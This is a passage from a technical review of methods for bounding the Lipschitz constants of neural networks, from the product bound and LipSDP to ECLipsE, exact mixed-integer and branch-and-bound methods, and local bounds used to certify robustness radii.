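Even with a single input, the problem is not easy if the network is deep. With one input and one hidden layer of $k$ neurons, the graph of $f$ has at most $k$ kinks, so one can check all $k+1$ slopes. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) builds a deep network from a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables, whose clauses each contain two variables or their negations. The network's input line has a separate interval for each of the $2^n$ settings of the variables, and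 the Lipschitz constant on each interval is $2^{n+1}$ times the number of clauses that setting satisfies. The network's depth grows only in proportion to $n$, and all its weights are 0, ±1 or ±2.

The Lipschitz constant of the whole network therefore determines the largest number of clauses that any setting can satisfy. Approximating that number to within a factor of $22/21$ is NP-hard, so approximating the Lipschitz constant that closely is NP-hard too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below about 4.8%. The choice of norm makes no difference because the network has one input and one output.

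These worst-case theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast and accurate on every network, but a fast algorithm may still be accurate on the networks people train in practice.

### The product bound

If every activation has constant 1, the composition rule gives the product bound:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \|W_K\|_2 \, \|W_{K-1}\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2 .$$

Scaman and Virmaux trace it to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and call it the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant that they know of. They extend it to any program whose steps have bounded derivatives. If step $k$ computes $g_k$ from earlier results, its bound is

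$$L_k = \sum_{i<k} \big(\max \|\partial_i g_k\|\big)\, L_i ,$$

with $L_0 = 1$ for the input itself. They call this algorithm AutoLip. For $\ln(1 + e^{x/2}) + |x/2 - \omega \sin x|$ with $\omega > 0$, the first term contributes $1/2$, and the two parts inside the absolute value contribute $1/2$ and $\omega$. The total of $1 + \omega$ happens to be the smallest constant. On a plain chain of layers, AutoLip reduces to the product bound.

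Most of the computation goes into finding the spectral norms. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $W$ and $W^\top$, rescales it to length 1, and estimates the norm as $\|Wv\|_2$. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, applies the same small set of weights at every position, but its full matrix may be too large to store. For example, a layer that turns 64 channels of $32 \times 32$ numbers into 64 more has 36,864 weights if each filter covers $3 \times 3$ positions, but its matrix has over four billion entries. Scaman and Virmaux avoid the matrix by noting that $W^\top W v$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12 \|f(v) - f(0)\|_2^2$ for a layer $f(v) = Wv + b$, so automatic differentiation can compute it.

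Power iteration approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below, because the matrix cannot stretch a vector of length 1 beyond that norm. Stopping early therefore gives an underestimate, which can lead to false certificates.

Gram iteration approaches from above. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $W$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, and the largest is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, also equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$, so it is never below $\sigma_1$. Forming $G = W^\top W$ squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate. The square root of $G$'s Frobenius norm is therefore a closer upper bound on $\sigma_1$. After $t$ such squarings the bound is

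$$\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,2^{t+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{t+1}} .$$

On the matrix $A$ with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$, whose spectral norm is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7082$, the two methods close in from opposite sides:

| Steps | Power iteration from $(1, 0)$ | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |

Gram iteration converges most slowly when all the singular values are equal. For 1,000 equal singular values, the Frobenius norm is 31.6 times the largest singular value, but five squarings cut the excess to about 11% and ten to about 0.3%. Each squaring is a matrix-matrix product, which takes more computation than a matrix-vector product, but Murray still prefers Gram iteration for certificates.

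### Rescaling the neurons

The product bound depends on the network's choice of weights as well as on the function it computes. Since $\max(0, cx) = c \max(0, x)$ for any positive $c$, one can divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and multiply its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing any output, but the layer norms can change. Suppose a network with two inputs returns $0.1 \max(0, 10x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_2)$. Its weight matrices have spectral norms 10 and 1, so the product bound is 10. Moving the factor of 10 from the first layer to the second makes both norms 1 and lowers the bound to 1, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant for this function.

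Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, turn this into a method. They search for the positive diagonal matrices $\Lambda_k$ that minimize

$$\|W_K \Lambda_{K-1}\|_2 \; \|\Lambda_{K-1}^{-1} W_{K-1} \Lambda_{K-2}\|_2 \cdots \|\Lambda_1^{-1} W_1\|_2 .$$

Every choice of $\Lambda_k$ gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. The formula holds for any activation that acts on each coordinate separately with Lipschitz constant 1, because the activation's Jacobian is diagonal and diagonal matrices commute.

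For a ReLU network with three layers of width 100, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the plain product bound was 26.78. A standard optimizer lowered the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also finds that the way a network is written affects the bounds. It compares several explicit formulas on ReLU networks built by hand to approximate $x^2$, whose exact Lipschitz constants are known from the construction. For one construction, the best formula gives the exact constant. When the same building block is represented differently, the best formula's bound grows linearly and all the others grow exponentially.

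### SeqLip

The activations offer another opening. Away from kinks, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is

$$J(x) = W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1 ,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The product bound is exact only if each $D_k$ carries the direction that $W_k$ stretches most into the direction that $W_{k+1}$ stretches most. A matrix that can only keep or delete coordinates usually cannot do this.

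SeqLip, the second algorithm by Scaman and Virmaux, accounts for part of this misalignment. With one hidden layer, it takes the largest value of $\|W_2 D W_1\|_2$ over all patterns $D$, including any that no input produces. With more layers, it uses the singular value decomposition to split each inner weight matrix into two factors, one for the hidden layer before it and one for the hidden layer after it. It then maximizes over each hidden layer's patterns separately and multiplies the maxima.

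Scaman and Virmaux calculate how much this could lower the bound in the best case. If each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest, and these directions are random and unrelated from layer to layer, each activation layer multiplies the bound by about $1/\pi$. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the bound would fall by a factor of $\pi^4 \approx 97$.

For hidden layers of up to 20 neurons, SeqLip can try every pattern. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the maximum by gradient ascent, a method they call Greedy SeqLip. This search can stop short of the maximum, so its result is an unproven estimate. It was within 1% of the exhaustive result wherever they could compare the two.

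To see how far the bounds lie from the truth, they trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, evaluating the gradient on a fine grid comes close to the smallest constant, though always from below:

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
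| 7 | 22,341 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, SeqLip's bound is almost eight times smaller than the product bound but still about 140 times the grid value. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound was $3.62 \times 10^7$, and Greedy SeqLip, using only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, gave $5.45 \times 10^6$. With the product bound, a margin of 10 certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, roughly 20,000 times smaller than a change of one brightness level in one pixel value. Scaman and Virmaux leave open whether AlexNet's true constant is also that large.

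### LipSDP

A small network shows what the product bound leaves out:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1) .$$

The network's output is 0 for negative $x$, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger $x$, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are the column $(1, 1)^\top$ and the row $(1, -1)$. Both have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2. Rescaling the neurons by positive factors $a$ and $b$ cannot lower this bound, because the product becomes $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}\,\sqrt{1/a^2 + 1/b^2}$, which is always at least 2.

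A ReLU never slopes downwards, so when $x$ rises, both neurons rise or stay level, and the minus sign makes their contributions partly cancel. The product bound doesn't account for this cancellation because it uses only the fact that slopes are at most 1 in size. The network's slope could reach the bound of 2 if one neuron could have slope 1 while the other had slope $-1$.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turn the missing fact into an inequality. Suppose an activation's slope between any two points lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If its input changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta z$, then

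$$(\Delta z - \alpha \Delta v)(\Delta z - \beta \Delta v) \le 0 .$$

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh satisfy this inequality with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, which simplifies it to $\Delta z\,(\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0$. GELU needs a wider range, with $\alpha \approx -0.13$ and $\beta \approx 1.13$.

In the small network, let the input change by $\Delta x$, the two neurons' outputs by $a$ and $b$, and the network's output by $\Delta y = a - b$. The biases cancel, so both neurons see the same input change $\Delta x$. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that

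$$\Delta x^2 - \Delta y^2 = (\Delta x - a - b)^2 + 2a(\Delta x - a) + 2b(\Delta x - b) .$$

The first term is a square, and the slope inequality makes the other two at least zero. So $|\Delta y| \le |\Delta x|$, which proves that the constant is 1.

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, has a computer search for proofs of this kind. It gives each neuron a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, adds up the neurons' slope inequalities weighted by their multipliers, and asks whether the weighted sum is enough to imply the Lipschitz inequality. In the small network, both multipliers were 2. For one hidden layer with slopes between 0 and 1, let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The condition is that the matrix

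$$\begin{pmatrix} I & -\tfrac12 W_1^\top \Lambda \\[2pt] -\tfrac12 \Lambda W_1 & \Lambda - F\, W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalues. If it does, then $1/\sqrt{F}$ is a Lipschitz bound.

To see why, multiply the matrix on both sides by the vector that stacks $\Delta x$ on top of the neurons' output changes $\Delta z$. The result is

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 - F \|\Delta y\|^2 - \sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta z_i (\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) ,$$

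which is at least zero when the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The sum is also at least zero, so $F\|\Delta y\|^2$ cannot exceed $\|\Delta x\|^2$. In the small network, $F = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 2$ turn the matrix into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0.

The matrix entries are linear in $F$ and the multipliers, so finding the largest $F$ is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard software solves without getting stuck at a poor local optimum. For a deeper network, the matrix has one block of rows and columns for the input and one for each hidden layer, and only neighbouring blocks interact.

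### Variants of LipSDP and an error in one of them

LipSDP-Neuron has a separate multiplier for every neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, which leaves fewer unknowns but can loosen the bound. Kuang and colleagues also point out that rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network does not affect the LipSDP-Neuron bound but can worsen the LipSDP-Layer bound.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate variant that used a full matrix of multipliers to link pairs of neurons. They assumed that if every neuron satisfies the slope inequality, the difference between two neurons does too. Pauli and colleagues published counterexamples to this in 2021.

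An example with two ReLUs shows why. Suppose the first neuron's input rises from $-2$ to $-1$, so its output stays at 0, and the second neuron's input rises from 0 to 0.5, so its output rises by 0.5. The first input change is 0.5 larger than the second, but the first output change is 0.5 smaller. Dividing the output difference by the input difference gives a slope of $-1$, which is outside the interval from 0 to 1. A "bound" from this variant can therefore lie below the true constant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) restricts the multipliers to a diagonal matrix to avoid these counterexamples.

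Abdeen and colleagues also use a standard device from control theory, the loop transformation, that can exploit the slope limits without an SDP. Any activation with slopes between 0 and 1 is half the identity plus a function whose slopes lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For ReLU, this is the formula $\max(0, x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 |x|$. For a network with one hidden layer it leads to

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \tfrac12 \|W_2 W_1\|_2 + \tfrac12 \|W_2\|_2 \|W_1\|_2 ,$$

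which never exceeds the product bound. In the small network $W_2 W_1 = 1 - 1 = 0$, so the bound is $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$, the same as LipSDP's.

### What the SDP costs

LipSDP scales poorly because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Abdeen and colleagues report that the semidefinite step in their own training method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, so a network with ten times as many neurons takes about a thousand times as long. Standard solvers handle semidefinite programs in polynomial time, so Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) overstate the growth in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* when they describe LipSDP's running time as exponential in the number of layers. Even cubic growth, however, makes the computation too slow for most networks in use.

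At the time, Fazlyab and colleagues knew of only two other methods that gave non-trivial global bounds for fully connected networks with more than two hidden layers. One was SeqLip, which they considered intractable without its greedy shortcut. The other, by Combettes and Pesquet, scales well with layer width but exponentially with the number of layers.

Solving a separate small SDP for each layer only gives back the product bound. Abdeen and colleagues show that the optimal value for layer $k$ is $\|W_k\|_2^2$, and multiplying these values and taking the square root gives that bound. LipSDP's advantage comes from a condition that links neighbouring layers, so a faster method has to pass some information from one layer to the next to keep that advantage.

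### Faster ways to solve the same problem

ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, does this. Eliminating the blocks of LipSDP's matrix one at a time turns the large condition into a chain of small ones. For slopes between 0 and 1, start with $M_0 = I$ and compute

$$M_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14 \Lambda_k W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k$$

for each hidden layer in turn, choosing the multipliers so that $M_k$ has only positive eigenvalues. The Lipschitz bound at the end is the square root of $\|W_K M_{K-1}^{-1} W_K^\top\|_2$. The matrix $M_k$ carries what later layers need to know about the earlier ones, and the cost grows only linearly with depth.

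ECLipsE has to fix each layer's multipliers before it has processed the whole network. This may loosen the bound but cannot invalidate it, because any multipliers that satisfy LipSDP's condition prove a bound. ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers by solving a small SDP that involves the weight matrices of consecutive layers. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula instead of solving an SDP.

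In the small network, the choice can lower the bound from 1.41 to nearly 1. With the same multiplier $\lambda < 2$ for both neurons, the matrix $M_1$ has eigenvalues $\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ and $\lambda$, and the final bound is $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. A rule that doesn't use $W_2$ might maximize the smaller eigenvalue, which gives $\lambda = 1$ and the bound of 1.41. Using $W_2$ to choose $\lambda$ can move it towards 2 and the bound towards 1.

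*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews the published comparisons and reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while ECLipsE-Fast's are usually looser. Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 successor to ECLipsE allows each neuron its own slope limits, whereas ECLipsE assumed a lower limit of zero. These slope limits make local bounds possible, since a neuron's slope varies less over a small region. The successor can also bound the effect of selected inputs on selected outputs, or the Lipschitz constant of a few consecutive layers.

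Kuang and colleagues timed ECLipsE on the MNIST network described above. It lowered the bound from 26.78 to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling the neurons had lowered the bound to 21.94, a little over half of that improvement, in about a ninth of the time. They add that the gap between the rescaled product bound and the SDP bounds nearly disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. This suggests trying rescaling first, although the test used one small network and the one-half figure may not carry over to others.

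Another approach keeps LipSDP's whole problem but changes the solver. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, replace the condition on the matrix with a penalty on its eigenvalues, which automatic differentiation can handle with much less memory. Their method, EP-LipSDP, has the same optimal bound as LipSDP, and they scaled it to networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Abdeen and colleagues caution that such a penalty still requires computing eigenvalues of a matrix with a row for every neuron, which also scales cubically.

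All these methods ignore the same information as LipSDP, so none of them can give a tighter bound than LipSDP without extra information. In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler proposed a way to tighten the bound further in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. According to Kuang and colleagues, the method wraps an exponential-time algorithm around an SDP to remove some of the remaining looseness. It therefore loses some of the speed that ECLipsE and EP-LipSDP had gained.

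### Exact methods

The smallest Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest operator norm among its linear pieces, so an exact method has to find that largest norm without listing every piece. A network with ten layers of 20 neurons has $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, combinations of on and off neurons, though most never occur.

LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, formulates the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Within a bounded input region, some neurons are always on or always off. Each of the others gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and linear constraints relate these variables to the input and the gradient. This suits the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, which linear constraints can express. The $\ell_2$ norm involves squares, so Sbihi and colleagues (2024) use a mixed-integer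 program with quadratic constraints.

LipBaB, which Bhowmick and colleagues published in 2021, uses branch and bound instead. The algorithm keeps a list of regions of the input space, each with an upper bound on the operator norm of the pieces inside it. It also keeps a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest norm found so far at any actual input. At each step it splits a region into smaller ones and computes tighter upper bounds for them. It can discard any region whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound, because no piece in that region can have a larger norm than the largest already found. Splittgerber extends this approach to other piecewise linear networks.

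In the small network from before, each neuron may be on or off before any splitting, so the slope lies between $-1$ and 1 and the upper bound is 1. The first sampled input is $x = 2$, where the slope is 0, so the lower bound is 0. The algorithm then splits the line at 0, where the first neuron switches on. To the left, both neurons are off and the slope is 0, so that region needs no further splitting. To the right, the first neuron is on and the slope is 1 or 0 depending on the second neuron, so the upper bound is still 1. The next sample, $x = 0.5$, has a slope of 1, which raises the lower bound to 1. The two bounds now agree, so the algorithm stops without splitting the line at 1.

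Branch and bound can be stopped early and still give a proved upper bound, the largest among the remaining regions, so it is useful even on networks too large to solve exactly. Like the mixed-integer programs, it takes exponential time in the worst case, and the NP-hardness theorem gives little hope of avoiding this. The running time depends more on the number of neurons whose state remains undecided than on the total number, so a small input region is much easier to handle than the whole input space.

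The table compares the methods. The last column gives the size of a network researchers have applied each method to, or the limit set by the method's computing requirements.

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Upper bound, if the norms are not underestimated | A few matrix multiplications per layer | AlexNet |
| Rescaled product bound | Upper bound, on the same condition | 31 seconds in the test by Kuang and colleagues | 3 layers of width 100 |
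| SeqLip, exhaustive | Upper bound | Up to $2^n$ patterns for a hidden layer of $n$ neurons | About 20 neurons per layer |
| Greedy SeqLip | Estimate without proof | Gradient ascent for each hidden layer | AlexNet |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Upper bound | Roughly cubic in the number of neurons | Small networks |
| ECLipsE | Upper bound, nearly as tight as LipSDP's | Linear in depth; 4 min 46 s in the same test | 3 layers of width 100 |
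| EP-LipSDP | Same optimal bound as LipSDP | Repeated eigenvalue computations | ImageNet networks |
| LipMIP, LipBaB | Smallest constant | Exponential in the worst case | Small networks or small input regions |

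## Why are the bounds loose, and does looking only near one input help?

Three gaps can separate a certified radius from the true distance to the decision boundary: the computed bound may exceed the smallest global constant, that constant may exceed any slope near the input, and the score may not fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. This two-class score has all three:

$$f(x) = 2 - \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1) - 4\max(0, x - 3) .$$

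The score is 2 for negative $x$. It falls to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, stays level until $x = 3$, and then drops with slope $-4$, crossing zero at $x = 3.25$. At the input $x = 0.5$ the score is 1.5, and the boundary is 2.75 away.

| Constant used | Value | Radius at $x = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | $\sqrt{54} \approx 7.35$ | 0.20 |
| Smallest global constant | 4 | 0.375 |
| Smallest local constant within 1.5 of the input | 1 | 1.5 |
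| True distance | | 2.75 |

Computing the global constant exactly would raise the radius only from 0.20 to 0.375, because the global constant includes the steep drop beyond $x = 3$, which is 2.5 away from the input. Looking only near the input raises the radius to 1.5. No Lipschitz constant can close the rest of the gap here, because dividing 1.5 by a slope of 1 would give the exact radius only if the score kept falling, and it stops falling at $x = 1$.

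### How much too large are product bounds?

Kuang and colleagues say the product bound is loose by a factor of anywhere from $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$, citing one earlier paper for each figure, but both figures need a qualification.

For $10^2$ they cite a plot in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which shows bounds on activation functions but no Lipschitz constants. They probably meant a plot in *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), which shows product bounds for several MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that are far larger than tighter bounds for the same networks. The text of *RecurJac* describes the tighter bounds only as "magnitudes smaller".

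The factor of $10^{20}$ comes from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced LipSDP. The network was untrained, with 100 layers and random weights, and the factor averages only about 1.6 per layer. Fazlyab and colleagues compared the product bound with another upper bound, which they computed by cutting the network into six-layer pieces, bounding each piece with LipSDP and multiplying the results. The product bound may therefore exceed the true constant by even more than a factor of $10^{20}$.

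The factors are smaller for trained networks and tend to grow with depth. In tests by Scaman and Virmaux, the product bound was 5 times the grid-search value at four layers and about 1,100 times at ten. For the three-layer MNIST network that Kuang and colleagues tested, the product bound was only 1.5 times the bound from ECLipsE, the layer-by-layer version of LipSDP.

Fazlyab and colleagues also report that LipSDP comes very close to the true constant on MNIST networks with five hidden layers. Their evidence is that its bound nearly equals $\|W_K \cdots W_1\|_2$, the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. In a ReLU network, this product is the Jacobian only at inputs that switch every neuron on, and if no such input exists, the norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ equals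 $x$, so its smallest constant is 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 2.

### Four causes of looseness

Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound is exact for one square weight matrix followed by an activation layer, for almost every choice of weights and biases. The bound can become loose once a second matrix follows. They identify four causes of this looseness, and the table gives a small example of each.

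| Cause | Network | Product bound | LipSDP | Smallest constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neuron | $\max(0, -1000\max(0, 1000x))$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | 0 |
| Biases | $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaling between layers | $0.1\max(0, 10x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_2)$ | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill-conditioned weights | A matrix that doubles one direction and halves another, then its inverse | 4 | 1 | 1 |

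A dead neuron gives the same output for every input. In the first network, the inner ReLU never returns a negative number, so the outer ReLU never receives a positive one and always returns 0. The product bound and LipSDP both use only the range of possible slopes, which for a ReLU is 0 to 1, so they allow for an input that switches both neurons on.

Whether a neuron is dead can depend on the whole network before it. Kuang and colleagues give the example

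$$\alpha \max\big(0,\; b - a - \max(0, z - a)\big) ,$$

where $z$ is the output of an earlier neuron and $\alpha$ is a large weight such as a million. The expression has slope $-\alpha$ while $z$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and it is constant everywhere else. If $z$ never enters that interval, these neurons contribute nothing to the Lipschitz constant. To find out, one has to determine which values the earlier layers can produce, and that is NP-hard in general.

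Subtracting one output from another cancels the biases, so the product bound and LipSDP do not use them. But biases determine where each neuron switches on, which can change the Lipschitz constant. For example, the smallest Lipschitz constant of $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ is 1. Changing the bias of $-1$ to 0 makes the two terms identical, and the constant falls to 0. The weights are unchanged, so LipSDP returns 1 for both networks, which is exact for the first but too large for the second.

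More neurons make the effect larger. Take 100 ReLUs with input weight 1, half with output weight 1 and half with $-1$. The product bound is 100 whatever the biases are, but the true constant depends on them. It is 0 if all the biases are equal, because the outputs cancel. It is 50 if all the positive neurons switch on before any negative one, and 1 if positive and negative neurons switch on alternately. LipSDP's bound must hold for every choice of biases, so it is at least 50 in all three cases. In a deep network, this can happen at every layer, so the error can grow exponentially with depth.

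The scaling problem arises because ReLU neurons can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs. Kuang and colleagues note that this rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

In the MNIST test, the best scaling alone gave just over half of ECLipsE's improvement. Neither method uses the biases, so the true Lipschitz constant may be well below even ECLipsE's bound of 17.88.

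The fourth cause concerns the condition number of a matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. Suppose that a network has no activations and that its square weight matrices multiply to the identity, whose smallest constant is 1. All the matrices before $W_K$ must then multiply to $W_K^{-1}$, and so

$$\|W_K\|_2 \, \|W_{K-1}\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2 \;\ge\; \|W_K\|_2 \, \|W_K^{-1}\|_2 ,$$

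where the right-hand side is the condition number of $W_K$. The same holds for every other matrix in the chain. A single matrix that stretches one direction ten times as much as another therefore forces the product bound up to at least 10, and the bound is exact only if every matrix stretches all directions equally. Without activations one could simply multiply the matrices and take the norm of the result. Activations between the layers rule this out, but the weights can still be ill-conditioned. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, some with much lower product bounds than others, and training can favour those.

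### Using each neuron's range

A local bound can avoid some of this looseness because many neurons cannot change state within a small ball around an input. The computation first bounds the range of values that each neuron can receive while the input stays in the ball. If the whole range is negative, the ReLU is off and has slope 0 throughout the ball, and if the whole range is positive, it is on and has slope 1. The Jacobian is then uncertain only because of the remaining neurons, whose slopes could be either 0 or 1.

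On the ball of radius 0.5 around $x = 2$, the two neurons in $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ receive values from 1.5 to 2.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. Both are always on, so the slope is exactly $1 - 1 = 0$. On the ball of the same radius around $x = 1$, the first neuron is always on but the second can be on or off, so the slope lies between 0 and 1.

The ranges depend on the biases, so this method uses information that LipSDP leaves out. It also detects the dead neuron in the first example, because the range computed for the outer ReLU's input contains no positive values in any ball. If the ball is so small that every neuron stays either active or inactive throughout it, a ReLU network is linear inside the ball, and its local constant is the operator norm of one matrix. The constant is therefore easy to compute for very small balls, even though the global problem is NP-hard.

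Methods differ in how they use the decided neurons. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, delete each neuron that is off throughout the ball. This removes one row from the weight matrix before the neuron and one column from the matrix after it. They then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting a row or column never increases a spectral norm, so the result cannot exceed the global product bound.

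In the small network, the second neuron is off throughout the ball of radius 0.25 around $x = 0.5$. Deleting it lowers the product bound from 2 to 1, the exact Lipschitz constant there. Around $x = 2$ both neurons are on, so neither can be deleted and the bound stays at 2, although the function is flat there.

RecurJac also uses the neurons that are on. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the Jacobian. With one hidden layer, each entry is the sum over neurons of incoming weight times slope times outgoing weight. For the upper limit, RecurJac gives the largest possible slope to each neuron whose weights have a positive product and the smallest possible slope to the others. Around $x = 2$ both slopes are fixed at 1, so both limits are 0.

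In a deeper network, RecurJac works backwards from the output. If the limits so far show that the output never falls when a certain neuron's output rises, the signs of the weights determine which slope of that neuron is the worst case. RecurJac fixes the slope at that value and merges the weights on either side of the neuron, which leaves a shallower network to bound. Finally, it takes the larger absolute value of the two limits for each entry and computes the norm of the resulting matrix.

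The same idea works for smooth activations. If a sigmoid neuron can only receive values between 4 and 6, its slope lies between about 0.0025 and 0.018, compared with 0 to 0.25 globally. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Xu and Sivaranjani's successor to ECLipsE, tightens each neuron's slope limits this way, layer by layer. As the ball shrinks, its bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the lowest any valid bound can be. A faster variant replaces the semidefinite program at each layer with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani also cite a 2022 method by Shi and colleagues that bounds local constants in the $\ell_\infty$ norm by passing ranges through the network.

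Zhang and colleagues found that RecurJac's local bounds were up to about 100 times smaller than those of Fast-Lip, an earlier and simpler algorithm. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one local bound on a single processor core, while Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. Two versions of RecurJac that work forwards from the input sometimes gave tighter bounds but took one hour and five hours respectively.

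### Why the gain fades as the region grows

In a larger ball, each neuron receives a wider range of values, so more neurons are undecided. The computed ranges also widen faster than the true ones. Suppose two neurons always have the same output, between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer receives the difference between them. The difference is always 0, but a method that treats the two ranges separately computes a range from $-1$ to 1. This error feeds into the next layer's ranges and grows with depth.

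In Zhang and colleagues' plots, RecurJac's bound rises as the radius grows, then levels off at a value that holds for the whole input space. That value is still orders of magnitude below the product bound, so the method also has some use as a global bound. Kuang and colleagues warn, however, that methods of this type give little information about large regions.

A local constant for a ball of radius $R$ cannot certify anything beyond $R$, so a large certified radius needs a large ball, which has a larger constant. For the score $4 - x^2$ at $x = 1$, the best choice of $R$ gave a certified radius of about 0.82, although the true distance is 1.

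Zhang and colleagues recover some of this loss with an integral. Consider the straight path from the input to a point at distance $R$. After travelling a distance $t$, the path is still inside the ball of radius $t$, so the slope there is at most the constant $L(t)$ for that smaller ball. The score can therefore change by at most

$$\int_0^R L(t)\, dt \;\le\; R\, L(R) .$$

For $4 - x^2$ at $x = 1$, the local constant is $L(t) = 2(1 + t)$, and its integral from $0$ to $R$ is $2R + R^2$. The integral reaches the score of 3 at $R = 1$, which is the true distance. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided the radius into 30 steps and used the largest constant on each step, so the result is still a valid bound.

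With this refinement, they measured the largest $\ell_\infty$ disturbance for which they could prove that the runner-up class would not overtake the winner. On a four-layer MNIST network, the average over 100 images was 0.0210 with RecurJac and 0.0160 with Fast-Lip. On a second network of the same design that was adversarially trained, meaning trained on inputs that an attack has disturbed, the averages were 0.0735 with RecurJac and 0.0423 with Fast-Lip.

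A local bound also must be recomputed for every input. At 10.5 seconds each, computing one local constant for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 29 hours on one core. Computing them at thirty radii per image would take more than a month.

Huang and colleagues' deletion method takes much less computation, but it still requires computing new spectral norms for each image. For one layer of their CIFAR-10 network, power iteration took 137 steps on average to converge, and stopping much earlier could produce false certificates.

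Skipping images for which a local bound could not change the outcome saves time. At the usual $\ell_2$ radius of $36/255$, the global bound already certified 51.0% of the test images. The network misclassified another 35.2%, either from the start or under attack, so no valid method could count them as correct and certified. Only the remaining 13.8% needed local bounds.

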